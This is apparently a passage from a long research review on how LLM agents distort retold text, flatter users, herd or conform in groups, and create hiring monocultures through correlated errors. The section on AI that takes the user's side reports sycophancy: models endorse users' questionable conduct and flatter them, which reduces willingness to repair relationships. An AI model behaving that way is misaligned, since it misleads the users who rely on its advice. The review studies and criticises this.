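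Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor in this sense. This alone is weak evidence, since random variation also tends to bring s below 1, but the differences in strength are informative. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and it quickly fell almost to zero. Attractors were weakest when models were told to rephrase the text and strongest when they were told to continue it, so models drifted more when they had more freedom. Some attractors also differed between models. Texts got shorter in chains of GPT-3.5 and longer in chains of GPT-4o-mini, both made by OpenAI.

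Results after one step did not reliably predict results after many. In one comparison, texts from Mistral-7B were less toxic than those from Llama3-8B after one step, but more toxic after nine. Developers mostly test models one response at a time, and such tests would have identified the wrong model as less toxic for any use in which AI systems rework one another's text.

Ghafouri and Ferrara went further, using chains of 100 steps and testing the results on human readers. They used Gemini 3.0 Flash, a relatively cheap Google model, and asked each copy to share the important parts of a message with the next AI agent. They ran 100 chains for each text. One text was a 195-word news story about a plan to renovate libraries, and they tracked 26 of its details. On average, the text shrank to about 50 words and kept about nine of those details. It always kept the name of the town. Hedges (words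 such as "likely" that express doubt) and the claims people made about the plan mostly disappeared within a step or two.

Tone and balance changed in other texts. Ten versions of a passage on artificial sweeteners ranged from very tentative to absurdly confident, the latter using phrases such as "mathematical fact". They started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness, and all ended near 4.4. An even-handed passage about data privacy started with three points of view and ended, on average, with fewer than one. When a text contained several political arguments, the more persuasive ones survived better, whichever side they supported.

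The results for emotion were odder. The researchers wrote the same announcement of a new job in five moods. After 100 steps, 96% of the anxious posts still read as mainly anxious and 94% of the angry ones as angry, but only 4% of the disgusted ones still read as disgusted. After one further instruction, to share the message with a human reader, only 27% of the anxious posts were still anxious, and more than half had become hopeful.

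For each kind of text, about 200 people read either an original or a version from the end of a chain. Readers of the original library story answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the retold version. Only 1% of the second group could identify the councilman who had opposed the plan. Yet readers found the retold sweetener texts more credible than the originals, by half a point to one point on a seven-point scale.

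Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that AI retelling can make content look more authoritative while making it less informative. Their results support this only in part. Readers noticed that the news story was thin. They rated a retold debate about a campus speaker as much less balanced than the original (4.5 against 6.5 out of 7), and they found the retold personal posts less genuine. The gain in credibility appeared in the sweetener texts, but the originals there were deliberately too timid or too bold, so readers may have been right to prefer something in the middle.

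### Inherited distortions and new ones

Some of these distortions come from people. LLMs drop details and hedges, as human storytellers do, and the model in the 2023 study favoured negative and stereotyped content just as people had. To show that AI amplifies any of these distortions, a study would have to compare people and models retelling the same texts under the same instructions. Neither Ghafouri and Ferrara nor Perez and colleagues tested a chain of people. A person asked to pass on the important parts of a 195-word story would also leave things out, but nobody has tested a chain of a hundred people on that task.

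Other changes are the opposite of those people make. People tend to drop expressions of doubt when they retell something, but in the sweetener experiment the overconfident texts also became more modest. Strong emotion helps a story spread among people, whereas Ghafouri and Ferrara's most excited posts lost about three points of intensity on a seven-point scale. Insults nearly vanish. These changes are probably due in part to fine-tuning, the further training developers use to make a model helpful and inoffensive. Perez and colleagues compared two models before and after fine-tuning, and found that it pulled texts more strongly toward a particular level of toxicity but barely changed that level. So the original training text, which developers also select, may explain much of the politeness.

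Whether the new distortions are bad depends on the message. A rumour is better if it loses its anger and false certainty as it spreads. But if a tenant writes a furious complaint about mould and the landlord's AI assistant summarises it as a hopeful note about the winter, the landlord loses information about how urgent the problem is and has no way of knowing that the tenant was angry. Prices and benefit categories also leave out information, but a summary in fluent prose is harder to recognise as a summary.

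At present, a message is unlikely to go through anywhere near a hundred steps. But half of the hedges were gone after one step, so their loss matters even in short chains. The drift towards a common tone takes more steps, so it would matter most where many AI agents pass work to one another before a person sees it.

### How much depends on the prompt

A broader objection to experiments of this kind is that the researchers' instructions may produce the results. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audits 576 studies in which several LLM agents simulate social behaviour, using six requirements. Agents should have distinct profiles, really interact and remember past events. The prompts should not dictate the result, the model should not be able to recognise the experiment, and the researchers should compare the outcome with data from real people. The audit found that 91% of the studies failed at least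 one requirement. Six leading models correctly identified the purpose of an experiment from its instructions 65% of the time, and they classified about half of the prompts as steering the agents too much.

One example is an earlier study of whether confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits what one already believes, leads LLM agents to believe fake news. The prompt included an instruction to show confirmation bias. With that instruction, 56% of the agents came to believe the fake news, compared with 33% without it.

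The audit also repeated a telephone-game experiment from a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, which is not one of the studies described above. In the original, 15 agents passed on a message after being told to be "as accurate as possible", or words to that effect, and the message survived quite well. When the auditors removed that instruction, the meaning decayed significantly faster. When they asked for inaccuracy instead, the decay was not reliably different from the decay with no instruction about accuracy.

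That result supports the criticism, but it isn't reassuring about AI retelling, because in this case the prompt had been hiding a distortion rather than creating one. Perez and colleagues likewise found that their chains drifted least under the strictest instructions, and their overall pattern held when they reworded the prompts. The criticism applies more to Ghafouri and Ferrara's study, which used a single prompt that asked for the important parts. An instruction to keep every caveat and attribution might have preserved many more of them. If so, much of the loss depends on the choice of prompt, and a news organisation or ministry that uses LLMs to condense documents can easily reduce it by changing its instructions.

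The audit's six requirements apply to studies that use LLMs as substitutes for people, and *The PIMMUR Principles* explicitly exempts research on how groups of machines themselves behave. Chains of LLMs are therefore acceptable evidence about what LLMs do to a text, but poor evidence about human rumours. Another limitation is that the repeated telephone game used GPT-3.5, a very old model by late 2026, and nobody has shown that decay occurs at the same rate with current models.

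### AI that takes the user's side

People who ask for personal advice often want a particular answer, whereas nobody in the retelling experiments cared which way the message changed. Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to agree with their users or flatter them too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured it in 11 leading models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which *Science* published in 2026. According to Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, the published version found that the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did.

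Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models told the poster they were not at fault in 51% of these cases. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about plainly questionable actions, such as deceiving someone or behaving irresponsibly.

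The Reddit comparison makes people look less sycophantic than they are. The researchers selected posts that the crowd had condemned, so the human rate of endorsement was zero by design. Strangers voting on a story about someone they will never meet are also unusually frank. Without AI, most people would have asked a friend, who has heard one side of the story and wants to keep the friendship. Friends are probably rather sycophantic too, but Cheng and colleagues did not measure how much.

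They did measure how sycophancy affects the person receiving it. In one experiment, 804 people read about a quarrel, imagined themselves in it, and saw either a flattering AI response or one that agreed with the crowd. In a more realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI over eight rounds. The researchers had adjusted the AI either to side with the user or not to. In these conversations, people who got the flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects in the imagined quarrels were more than twice as large. Participants' personalities, backgrounds and attitudes to AI made little difference.

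People reported these intentions straight after a conversation, and no one checked whether they later apologised. Everyone talked to some kind of AI, so the experiment also cannot show whether a flattering AI is worse than no advice. It does show that the choice between two versions of the same product can change how people see their own conduct. One likely reason is that the flattering version less often mentioned the other person or considered their point of view.

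Participants rated the flattering responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted that AI more and were more willing to use it again. Developers use ratings like these to train their models, so users' preferences can make the next model more sycophantic. This differs from the faces experiment, where the network learned a bias from inconsistent answers. These ratings may be perfectly consistent, but they measure whether people liked the advice rather than whether it helped them. Training on them repeats the mistake schools make when they drill pupils for the test.

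People with a bad idea about a quarrel have traditionally had some protection because others would hear it and object. That protection weakens if they first talk to a system that agrees with them, and such conversations are becoming common. Cheng and colleagues cite surveys in which 30% of teenagers said they had serious conversations with an AI instead of with people, and nearly half of respondents under 30 had asked one for relationship advice. Hopkins and colleagues note that developers have begun to study the problem and introduce safeguards, but consider these efforts uneven and want independent testing. Cheng and colleagues made a less flattering model for their experiment, so building one is possible, but its developer would have to accept somewhat lower ratings from users even though it served them better.

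## Herding in music choices and trading

When people or AI agents choose one after another and can see what earlier ones chose, they may go along with the crowd. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed that this can lead a group to the wrong choice even if every member reasons perfectly. Banerjee called this herding and the other three called it an information cascade, terms that mean essentially the same thing according to *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021).

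### How careful people follow one another into a mistake

Suppose people choose in turn between two restaurants, one of which is better. Each person has a private tip that is right two times in three. They can see which restaurant each earlier person chose, but not that person's tip. When the evidence is evenly balanced, they toss a coin.

The first person follows their own tip. The second person chooses the same restaurant if their tip agrees and tosses a coin if it disagrees. If the first two people choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. If they choose the same restaurant, the third person should join them even if their own tip disagrees, because the first choice certainly reflects a tip, which cancels out the third person's, and the second choice probably reflects one too. Since the third person would join them either way,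 their choice reveals nothing about their tip. The fourth person is then in the same position as the third and should also join, as should everyone after them.

The first two people both choose the better restaurant if both tips are right (4/9), or if the first is right, the second is wrong and the coin favours the first (2/3 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/9). That makes 5/9. By the same reasoning, they both choose the worse one with probability 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases they cancel out and the next two people start again. The chance that the group ends up at the worse restaurant is therefore

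(2/9) / (5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7

or about 29%, however many people follow. A person acting alone would be wrong 33% of the time, so the group has gained very little from its size. If 101 people had instead pooled their tips and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong less than once in a thousand times.

Such a cascade is also fragile. A third person who joins the crowd against their own tip has only a 5/9 (56%) chance of being right. If a newspaper review as reliable as one private tip contradicted the crowd, the next people would go back to following their own tips. In laboratory versions of the model, people trust their own information more often than they should in theory. This breaks many cascades and gives later people new information to learn from.

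### How people chose unfamiliar songs

The Music Lab experiments (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested how people influence one another's choices of music. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) describe the design and reuse the data in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. Participants entered parallel online markets, or "worlds", where they could listen to and download the same 48 songs by unknown bands. In each of two experiments, eight worlds showed how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song, and a ninth "independent" world hid the counts.

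The first experiment arranged the songs in a random grid, and the second listed them with the most downloaded at the top. Hashemi and colleagues call these conditions weak and strong influence. In both, popularity was more unequal when people could see the download counts, and the same song could do well in one world and badly in another. The ranked list made both effects larger.

But the crowd partly corrected its early mistakes. In 2022 van de Rijt reanalysed the data by splitting each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and comparing both with the songs' popularity in the independent world. The later half matched that popularity more closely in 15 of the 16 worlds. The average rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two rankings were identical, rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence.

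People in the restaurant example have one tip each and cannot taste the food before they choose, whereas Music Lab's participants could listen to a song before downloading it. A high download count might persuade someone to play a dull song, but if they then decided not to download it, later participants would see a slightly less misleading count.

### How AI agents chose songs

Hashemi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 13 language models. For each model they created one independent world of 1,440 agents and sixteen influence worlds of 720 agents each, eight with weak influence and eight with strong. The experiment used 168,480 agents in all. Every agent had an invented age, gender, country and taste in music. An agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In the influence worlds it also saw how many recommendations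 each song had already received.

The main measure was how far the recommendations in each world diverged from what the same model recommended without any counts:

divergence = sum over all songs of p × log(p / q)

Here p is a song's share of recommendations in the influence world and q is its share in the independent world. If every song has the same share in both worlds, the divergence is zero. Suppose all 48 songs are equally popular in the independent world, but agents who see the counts spread their recommendations evenly over only 15 songs. The divergence is then about 1.2 using natural logarithms, which is close to the 13 models' average under strong influence.

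The models' average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. The gap is narrower under strong influence because the ranked list affected people proportionally more. People tend to pick from the top of a list even when its order is random, but most of the models hardly did. So part of the apparent human herding under strong influence may come from people not wanting to read all 48 titles.

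Early choices also mattered more among AI agents than among people. Under weak influence, the choices of the first 30 people in a world predicted later people's downloads poorly (a correlation of 0.32), and choices in the independent world predicted them much better (0.74). For 12 of the 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices were the better predictor. The most extreme case was Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, under strong influence. The shares of the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted those of the other 690 almost perfectly (0.998), while the model's independent choices barely predicted them (0.118).

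The AI agents also lacked people's tendency to correct themselves. From the first half of a run to the second, some worlds moved towards the model's independent ranking and others moved away, and under strong influence the average change was near zero. Hashemi and colleagues do not rule out that the agents would have corrected themselves in longer runs. But roughly similar human groups had already begun to do so, so this is the clearest sign in the experiment that a correction mechanism had weakened.

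More capable models herded less. The correlation between a model's score on a general intelligence index and its divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the second figure fell just short of statistical significance. Models that reason at length before they answer diverged much less than the others, and GPT-5 nearly matched people under strong influence. All 13 models are weaker than the best available in late 2026, so the average result probably overstates how much current models would herd on this task. Even so, the more capable models did not reliably correct themselves.

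The comparison with people is only rough, because people listened to songs and chose whether to download them, while the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. People could also sample as many songs as they liked, while the agents had to choose exactly four. When Hashemi and colleagues let the agents pick 12, the average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75. Reading lyrics may also give a model a weaker preference than hearing a song gives a person, which would make the model less likely to reject a popular song. Measuring how much of the ninefold difference comes from AI would require a human group doing the agents' exact task.

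Each world also contained copies of a single model. Their invented ages and tastes make the copies somewhat different, but a mix of several models might disagree more like people do. Even without seeing any counts, the agents concentrated their recommendations on fewer songs than people did.

In the independent worlds, where Hashemi and colleagues hid the counts and split a model's agents into two groups, the groups made almost the same recommendations. This suggests that a company using many agents to review job applications could reduce herding by having each agent give its verdict before seeing the others'. Some courts have junior judges speak first for a similar reason. The rule is easier to enforce with software than with people, who may confer beforehand.

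### AI traders that ignored the crowd

Herding can do more damage in financial markets than in music charts, because it can push prices far from what assets are worth. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), US Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee tested whether AI agents herd when they trade. They copied an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino (2009) ran with 32 finance professionals in London.

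In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Eight traders take part in eight rounds. A white signal suggests that the asset is worth 100 and a blue signal that it is worth 0, and the signal is right 70% of the time. In each round, every trader decides in advance what to do if their signal is white and what to do if it is blue. A computer then picks one trader, shows them their signal and carries out their decision. Everyone sees whether that trader bought, sold or did nothing. A computerised dealer sets the price, which starts at 50 and changes in response to the trades.

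There were two main versions. In the first, the dealer knows that all the traders have signals, so the price fully reflects what their trades reveal, and traders always do best to buy on a white signal and sell on a blue one. In the second, the dealer thinks there is only a 15% chance that anyone has news about the asset, and so barely moves the price in response to trades. The traders know that there is news, so after several purchases they can reasonably conclude that the asset is underpriced, and buying may be profitable even on a blue signal.

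Hansen and Lee ran both versions with four language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro) and averaged the results. They call a decision rational if the trader buys on white and sells on blue. An updated version of the paper, Hansen and Lee (2026), also separates human herding from other behaviour:

| Share of decisions | People, version 1 | AI, version 1 | People, version 2 | AI, version 2 |
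|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal ("rational") | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Followed one signal, no trade on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Herded | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Traded against the crowd whatever the signal | 9% | 9% | 2% | 0% |
| Other, mostly not trading at all | 21% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

The AI agents herded less than the professionals, but the professionals hardly herded either. In the second version, most of the difference in rational decisions comes from people who declined to trade on one or both signals. The study is therefore good evidence that these models act on their own information, but weaker evidence that AI would prevent bubbles, since there was little human herding to remove.

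Calling the AI agents "rational" in the second version is also an overstatement. Herding would have been more profitable in 37% of their decisions, but they never chose it. In one round, earlier traders had bought four times, sold once and passed once, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 reasoned that the asset was worth 70 on a white signal and 30 on a blue one, so it would buy on white and sell on blue. It based those values only on its own signal. A trader who also considered the earlier trades would have valued the asset at 96 on white and 83 on blue, and would have bought either way.

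The AI agents traded against the crowd in the first version because of the same oversight. After a run of sales had pushed the price down to about 16, some agents bought even on a blue signal because they thought the asset was worth 30. They had overlooked why the price was so low.

A mistake like this costs the trader money but can help everyone else. In the restaurant example, a person who follows their own tip against the crowd is slightly more likely to get a bad meal, but the people behind them learn what the tip was. If everyone followed their own tip, a latecomer who counted the choices would almost certainly find the better restaurant. Markets likewise benefit when traders act on what they know, even if copying others would earn them more.

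A bank would probably not keep using an agent that gave up so much profit. Hansen and Lee therefore tried a variation meant to represent an AI tuned for profit, in which they told the agents in the prompt whenever herding was the best choice. The agents then herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Nova Pro still never herded.

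Hansen and Lee's results stayed much the same when they described the agents as professional traders trained to make money for their firms, so a profit goal alone was not enough to produce this change. The agents herded only if the prompt specified when following the market would be profitable. A real trading firm does not know this in advance, although it could train a model on past trades to look for such moments.

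The high share of rational decisions also depended on a trivial detail. In the second version, the share fell to 51% when red meant good news and green meant bad. Claude 3.5 got every decision the wrong way round, presumably because red usually means a loss in financial text. Claude 3.7 was unaffected, so newer models may be less prone to this mistake.

### Why the agents herded in one experiment and not the other

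Differences between the models probably don't explain the different results. The two studies had no model in common, but the trading experiment used fairly old models, and in Hashemi and colleagues' study the less capable models herded most. If age or ability determined whether models herd, the ones trading should have herded too.

Price does not seem to explain why the trading results differ from the music results. Buying what everyone else buys gets more expensive, while recommending a popular song costs nothing, but Hansen and Lee also ran a third version in which the price stayed at 50 throughout. In that version, which is close to the restaurant example, herding is profitable as soon as purchases outnumber sales by two, or the reverse. The AI agents still followed their own signals in more than 99% of decisions.

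A more convincing explanation is that the agents had different information in the two experiments. The trading prompt gave every agent a private signal and said exactly how reliable it was. An agent could turn this into a number (70 or 30) and compare it with the price, without using any other information. An agent choosing among 48 song titles had no such figure. If "Plastic Moons" had 40 recommendations and "Clouds in My Tea" had two, those counts were the only numbers it had. In both experiments, the agents seem to have relied on whatever information was easiest to use.

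The instructions also differed. Hansen and Lee's agents had a payoff to earn, while Hashemi and colleagues' agents had to say whether they would recommend a song to other people, which arguably gave them more reason to consider its popularity. The way agents learn of each other's answers matters too. When *The PIMMUR Principles* replaced a tally of other agents' answers with a round-table discussion, the herding that an earlier study had reported shrank and in some set-ups disappeared.

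*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that, on questions with right answers, models went along with the majority 13.3% of the time when the prompt did not say who the others were, and 16.7% of the time when the majority belonged to the model's own group, for instance other AI systems. In an older study of people, the equivalent rates were 32% and 58%. The two studies used different tasks, but models seem less inclined than people to follow a majority when they have their own grounds for an answer.

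AI is more likely to amplify herding where quality is subjective or hard to judge and popularity is visible, as in product recommendations. It may reduce herding where each agent has clear information of its own. A direct test of this would give trading agents a vague hint instead of a precise signal, or give music agents a numerical estimate of how much they would like each song. Traders that never copy one another could still all make the same trade if they used the same model to read the same news, but this would be a correlated error rather than a cascade.

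### Groups of AI agents that get stuck

In the restaurant example, a cascade starts by chance, but agents may also begin with a leaning. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied how strong that leaning must be to withstand a majority. They gave groups of 50 identical agents a pair of opposing opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". At each step, one agent saw a list of all the others' opinions and chose which of the two to support. The experiment covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

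One formula described nearly all the results. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion is

P = ½ × {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The number m describes the rest of the group. It is 1 if everyone supports the first opinion, −1 if everyone supports the second and 0 if they are evenly divided. The strength of the tendency to follow the majority is β, and h is the model's own leaning towards the first opinion.

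If β is 2 and h is 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion 60% of the time. If 95% of the group supports the second opinion (m = −0.9), the agent chooses the first only 4% of the time, so the majority persists. If h is 0.5 instead, the agent chooses the first opinion 88% of the time in an evenly divided group and 17% of the time against the same 95% majority. That majority therefore shrinks to about 83%, which makes the next agents more likely to choose the first opinion, and the group soon switches sides. With β at 2, the leaning h has to exceed about 0.27 for a group to switch in this way. If β is below 1, groups never get stuck.

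By this measure, a group of Gemma 3 27B agents could get stuck on the side it would not otherwise favour for more than 60% of the opinion pairs. The share was about 60% for the Gemini model in the study and 30% for the ChatGPT one. Groups always settled on renewable energy, however many agents started out in favour of fossil fuels. De Marzo and colleagues also added agents that never changed their opinion, and found that these could shift a group to a new majority opinion that lasted after they were removed. Testing one agent at a time would not reveal this shift, because the individual agents had not changed.

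But the set-up made conformity easy. Agents saw only labels, without arguments, and had no memory of their earlier thinking. The researchers turned reasoning off or to a minimum in the models that had it, and reasoning models herded least in the music experiment. The study shows that AI groups can get stuck, as human groups also do. It had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show that AI groups get stuck more often.

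De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models followed the majority more closely than smaller ones from the same family, although the difference was pronounced in only one of three families. This seems to contradict the music experiment, where more capable models herded less. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), which reanalyses earlier work by De Marzo and others, suggests a way to reconcile the two findings. It concludes that a model's response to a narrow majority depends on how well it can detect that majority in a long list of opinions. A better model would then look more conformist partly because it counts better. The music experiment gave models the totals, so better models had no counting advantage and could show their ability by judging the lyrics.

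### When people and AI agents share a group

Most groups that use AI will still include people. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) compared a group of people, groups of AI agents and a group that was half of each. Each group formed a five-by-five grid, and each position began with a statement for or against the claim that red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. In each of eight rounds, participants read the statements next to their position, picked the one the group would most likely agree with and rewrote it. Nobody knew which statements came from AI. The agents were copies of Grok-4-Fast, a model from the company that runs the social network X.

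The researchers had another AI model score each statement as −1 (against the claim), 0 (neutral or mixed) or 1 (for it), and measured polarisation by the variance of the scores. A 14 to 11 split, like the one at the start, has a variance of 0.99. After eight rounds, the variance had fallen to 0.45 in the human group, an average of 0.36 in the AI groups and 0.20 in the mixed group. The mixed group no longer had any statements against the claim.

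This evidence is too weak to conclude that adding AI reduces polarisation. Gaubert and colleagues ran the human and mixed groups only once each, and describe their results as preliminary. They ran the AI groups 21 times, and the margin of error they report implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 between runs. If human and mixed groups vary as much, the gap of 0.25 between them could easily be chance. The study also used only one question and one AI model.

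The effect of the instructions is better established because it rests on 42 runs. Final polarisation averaged 0.57 when the researchers asked AI agents for their own opinion, and 0.36 when they asked for what the group would agree with. So a platform that adds AI agents to its discussions could make those discussions noticeably more or less polarised by changing a sentence in the agents' instructions that users never see.

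*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports that people were less willing to adopt wording they believed an AI had written, but more willing to adopt wording close to the rest of the group's. The second effect grows as AI agents make up more of a group, because their wording becomes the group's norm. In groups with many agents, people were most willing to adopt the AI's wording and least satisfied with the consensus. Agreement in such a group is therefore poor evidence that the people in it have been persuaded.

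## Many users relying on the same few models

If a thousand people separately ask the same chatbot to name a bakery, many of them will get similar names, even though they haven't copied each other. Hiding other people's choices can prevent a cascade of copying, but it won't make the chatbot's suggestions more varied.

### Rejection by every employer

Suppose five employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five reject her in about 0.03% of cases (0.2⁵). If they all use the same screening tool, they make the same errors, so all five reject her in 20% of cases. Each employer is as accurate as before, but her risk of rejection by all five is about 600 times as high. Researchers call this arrangement algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

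Most real cases are somewhere in between. As a rough model, suppose the employers share one verdict in a quarter of cases and judge independently in the rest, so the correlation between any two employers' errors is 0.25. All five then reject the good applicant about 5% of the time (0.25 × 20%, plus a negligible amount from the independent cases). So a modest overlap removes most of the protection that five separate employers seem to offer.

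Human recruiters also share biases. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) cites research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a non-native accent. Employers and universities also relied on the same exams and degrees long before they had AI. An applicant with a strong accent or a bad exam result never had five independent chances, so the human baseline is presumably well above 0.03%.

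Hedden and Raghavan also object that the arithmetic assumes an employer hires everyone who passes a fixed standard, so that more independent judgements mean more jobs. But if there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people go without work whichever tools the employers use. Someone who narrowly misses out at one firm may be first in line at the next, even if both firms use the same ranking. This is a good objection where the number of places is fixed, but it is weaker for something like lending, where a bank can approve more loans if it finds more safe borrowers.

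Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that a shared tool would leave the same people out year after year, because any decent tool would take account of new qualifications and recent work. They show that separate tools can have the same effect. Suppose two employers, each with one job to fill, rank three candidates. One ranks them A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, so A and C get the jobs. If both rankings reverse the next year, A and C get the jobs again and B is still unemployed. A shared tool may be easier to correct, since auditors have only one ranking to check for discrimination.

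### How a better tool can lead to worse hiring

The best-known result on monoculture is that firms can hire worse people when they share a more accurate tool. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each have one job to fill from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or use a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for every customer. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. Under certain conditions, however good the recruiters are, a vendor's ranking can be more accurate and still lead the two firms to hire worse people than if neither used it. Each firm would nevertheless do best to use that ranking, whatever the other does.

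An invented example, based on one of the paper's ranking models, shows how this can happen. Three candidates are worth £20,000, £10,000 and nothing to either firm. A firm's own recruiters rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the tool does so 60% of the time. If both firms use their own recruiters, each gains £12,415 on average. If one firm switches to the tool, its average gain rises to £12,766, so it switches. Its rival's gain falls to £12,288, which the rival can raise to £12,358 by switching too. Both firms then gain £57 less than when they both used their own recruiters.

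The loss comes from the second hire, because when both firms use the same list, whoever hires second takes the second name on it. If the list overrates its top two candidates, the firms hire both. A firm with its own list ranks the remaining candidates independently. A more accurate tool also somewhat harms the rival of the firm using it, because that firm is more likely to take the best candidate when it hires first.

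Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof requires that a fresh opinion be better on average than the second name on an equally accurate shared list, and that a less accurate rival leave better candidates behind. Both conditions always hold in the model used for the example, where a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. In another standard model, a fresh opinion is no better than the second name on the shared list, and sharing a list does no harm. The proof also assumes that the firms' own rankings are independent of each other, which would be false if recruiters had common prejudices.

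Even where the conditions hold, the firms lose only if the tool is just slightly better than the recruiters. In the example, it must put the best candidate first between 59.3% and 60.5% of the time for both firms to lose. Below that range, a firm whose rival had the tool would rather keep its own recruiters, and above it, both firms are better off with the tool. The losses are also usually small. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one case with a loss of about 4% and another, with three firms, where each firm's average gain falls from 0.552 to 0.551. However, they could also construct cases in which a positive total becomes negative.

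Later work on the size of the loss is mostly reassuring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the loss in a hiring market of this kind and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve greatly when firms treat a shared ranking as one input to their strategy instead of just following it. For example, a firm might avoid candidates all its rivals are pursuing.

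Sharing a single tool is a disadvantage because it contains less information than many separate assessments. Hedden and Raghavan simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates and averaged all the firms' independent estimates into one shared ranking. This pooled ranking produced the best hires, separate rankings did almost as well, and an ordinary shared tool did worse than both. Pooling could therefore remove the disadvantage of sharing, but somebody would have to pay for all the separate assessments, and a vendor has little reason to do so if one assessment sells almost as well.

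The objection Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps most compelling is that a shared system may stop looking for better options too early. In another simulation, people took turns choosing between two options, and each picked whichever had the better record so far. If everyone saw the same record, a run of bad luck could lead them all to abandon the better option, and nobody would then collect the evidence to show they were wrong. Splitting people into groups with separate records made their combined evidence more likely to identify the better option. Something similar happens when a hiring platform stops showing a good candidate because the first few recruiters scrolled past.

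### How often different models make the same mistake

Using models from different companies helps employers avoid a monoculture only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when from different companies.

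Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because exam writers include wrong answers that look right, and students tend to choose the same ones. Kim and colleagues did not test people, so the 60% figure has no human baseline.

The same researchers had 20 models score real résumés for real job descriptions, then simulated a labour market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none. If all the firms had used one model, the figure would have been 75%, because every firm would have interviewed the same people. Some of the rejected applicants were probably unsuitable, but using several models gave applicants more chances than using one.

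In another version, each firm could hire only one person, which fixed the number of jobs. Of the markets that used AI, the one with a single shared model did worst at matching firms with the best applicants. The one that used the latest models from several companies did best, presumably because the greater accuracy of these models outweighed their tendency to share more errors than models picked at random. Sharing a model also helped some applicants. Those it ranked highly could choose among several firms, and people who could send only a few applications were at less of a disadvantage. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to get a job when all firms shared a model, and about seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random.

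More recent measurements suggest that the benefit of mixing models varies a lot. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied 15 openly available models and inferred from their internal activity which statements they treated as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation between their errors only from 0.36 to 0.26. If two employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 20% of the time, the chance that both do so is 4% plus 16% times the correlation. The same fall in correlation would cut that chance from 9.8% to 8.2%, still about double the 4% expected if the employers' errors were independent.

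*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a much sharper divide. Across 62 tasks, the deviations of one group of leading models were strongly correlated (0.90 on average), but those of Claude and Gemini hardly correlated with each other (0.12) or with the group. An employer therefore can't judge how independent two models are by who made them, and would have to test them on the task in question.

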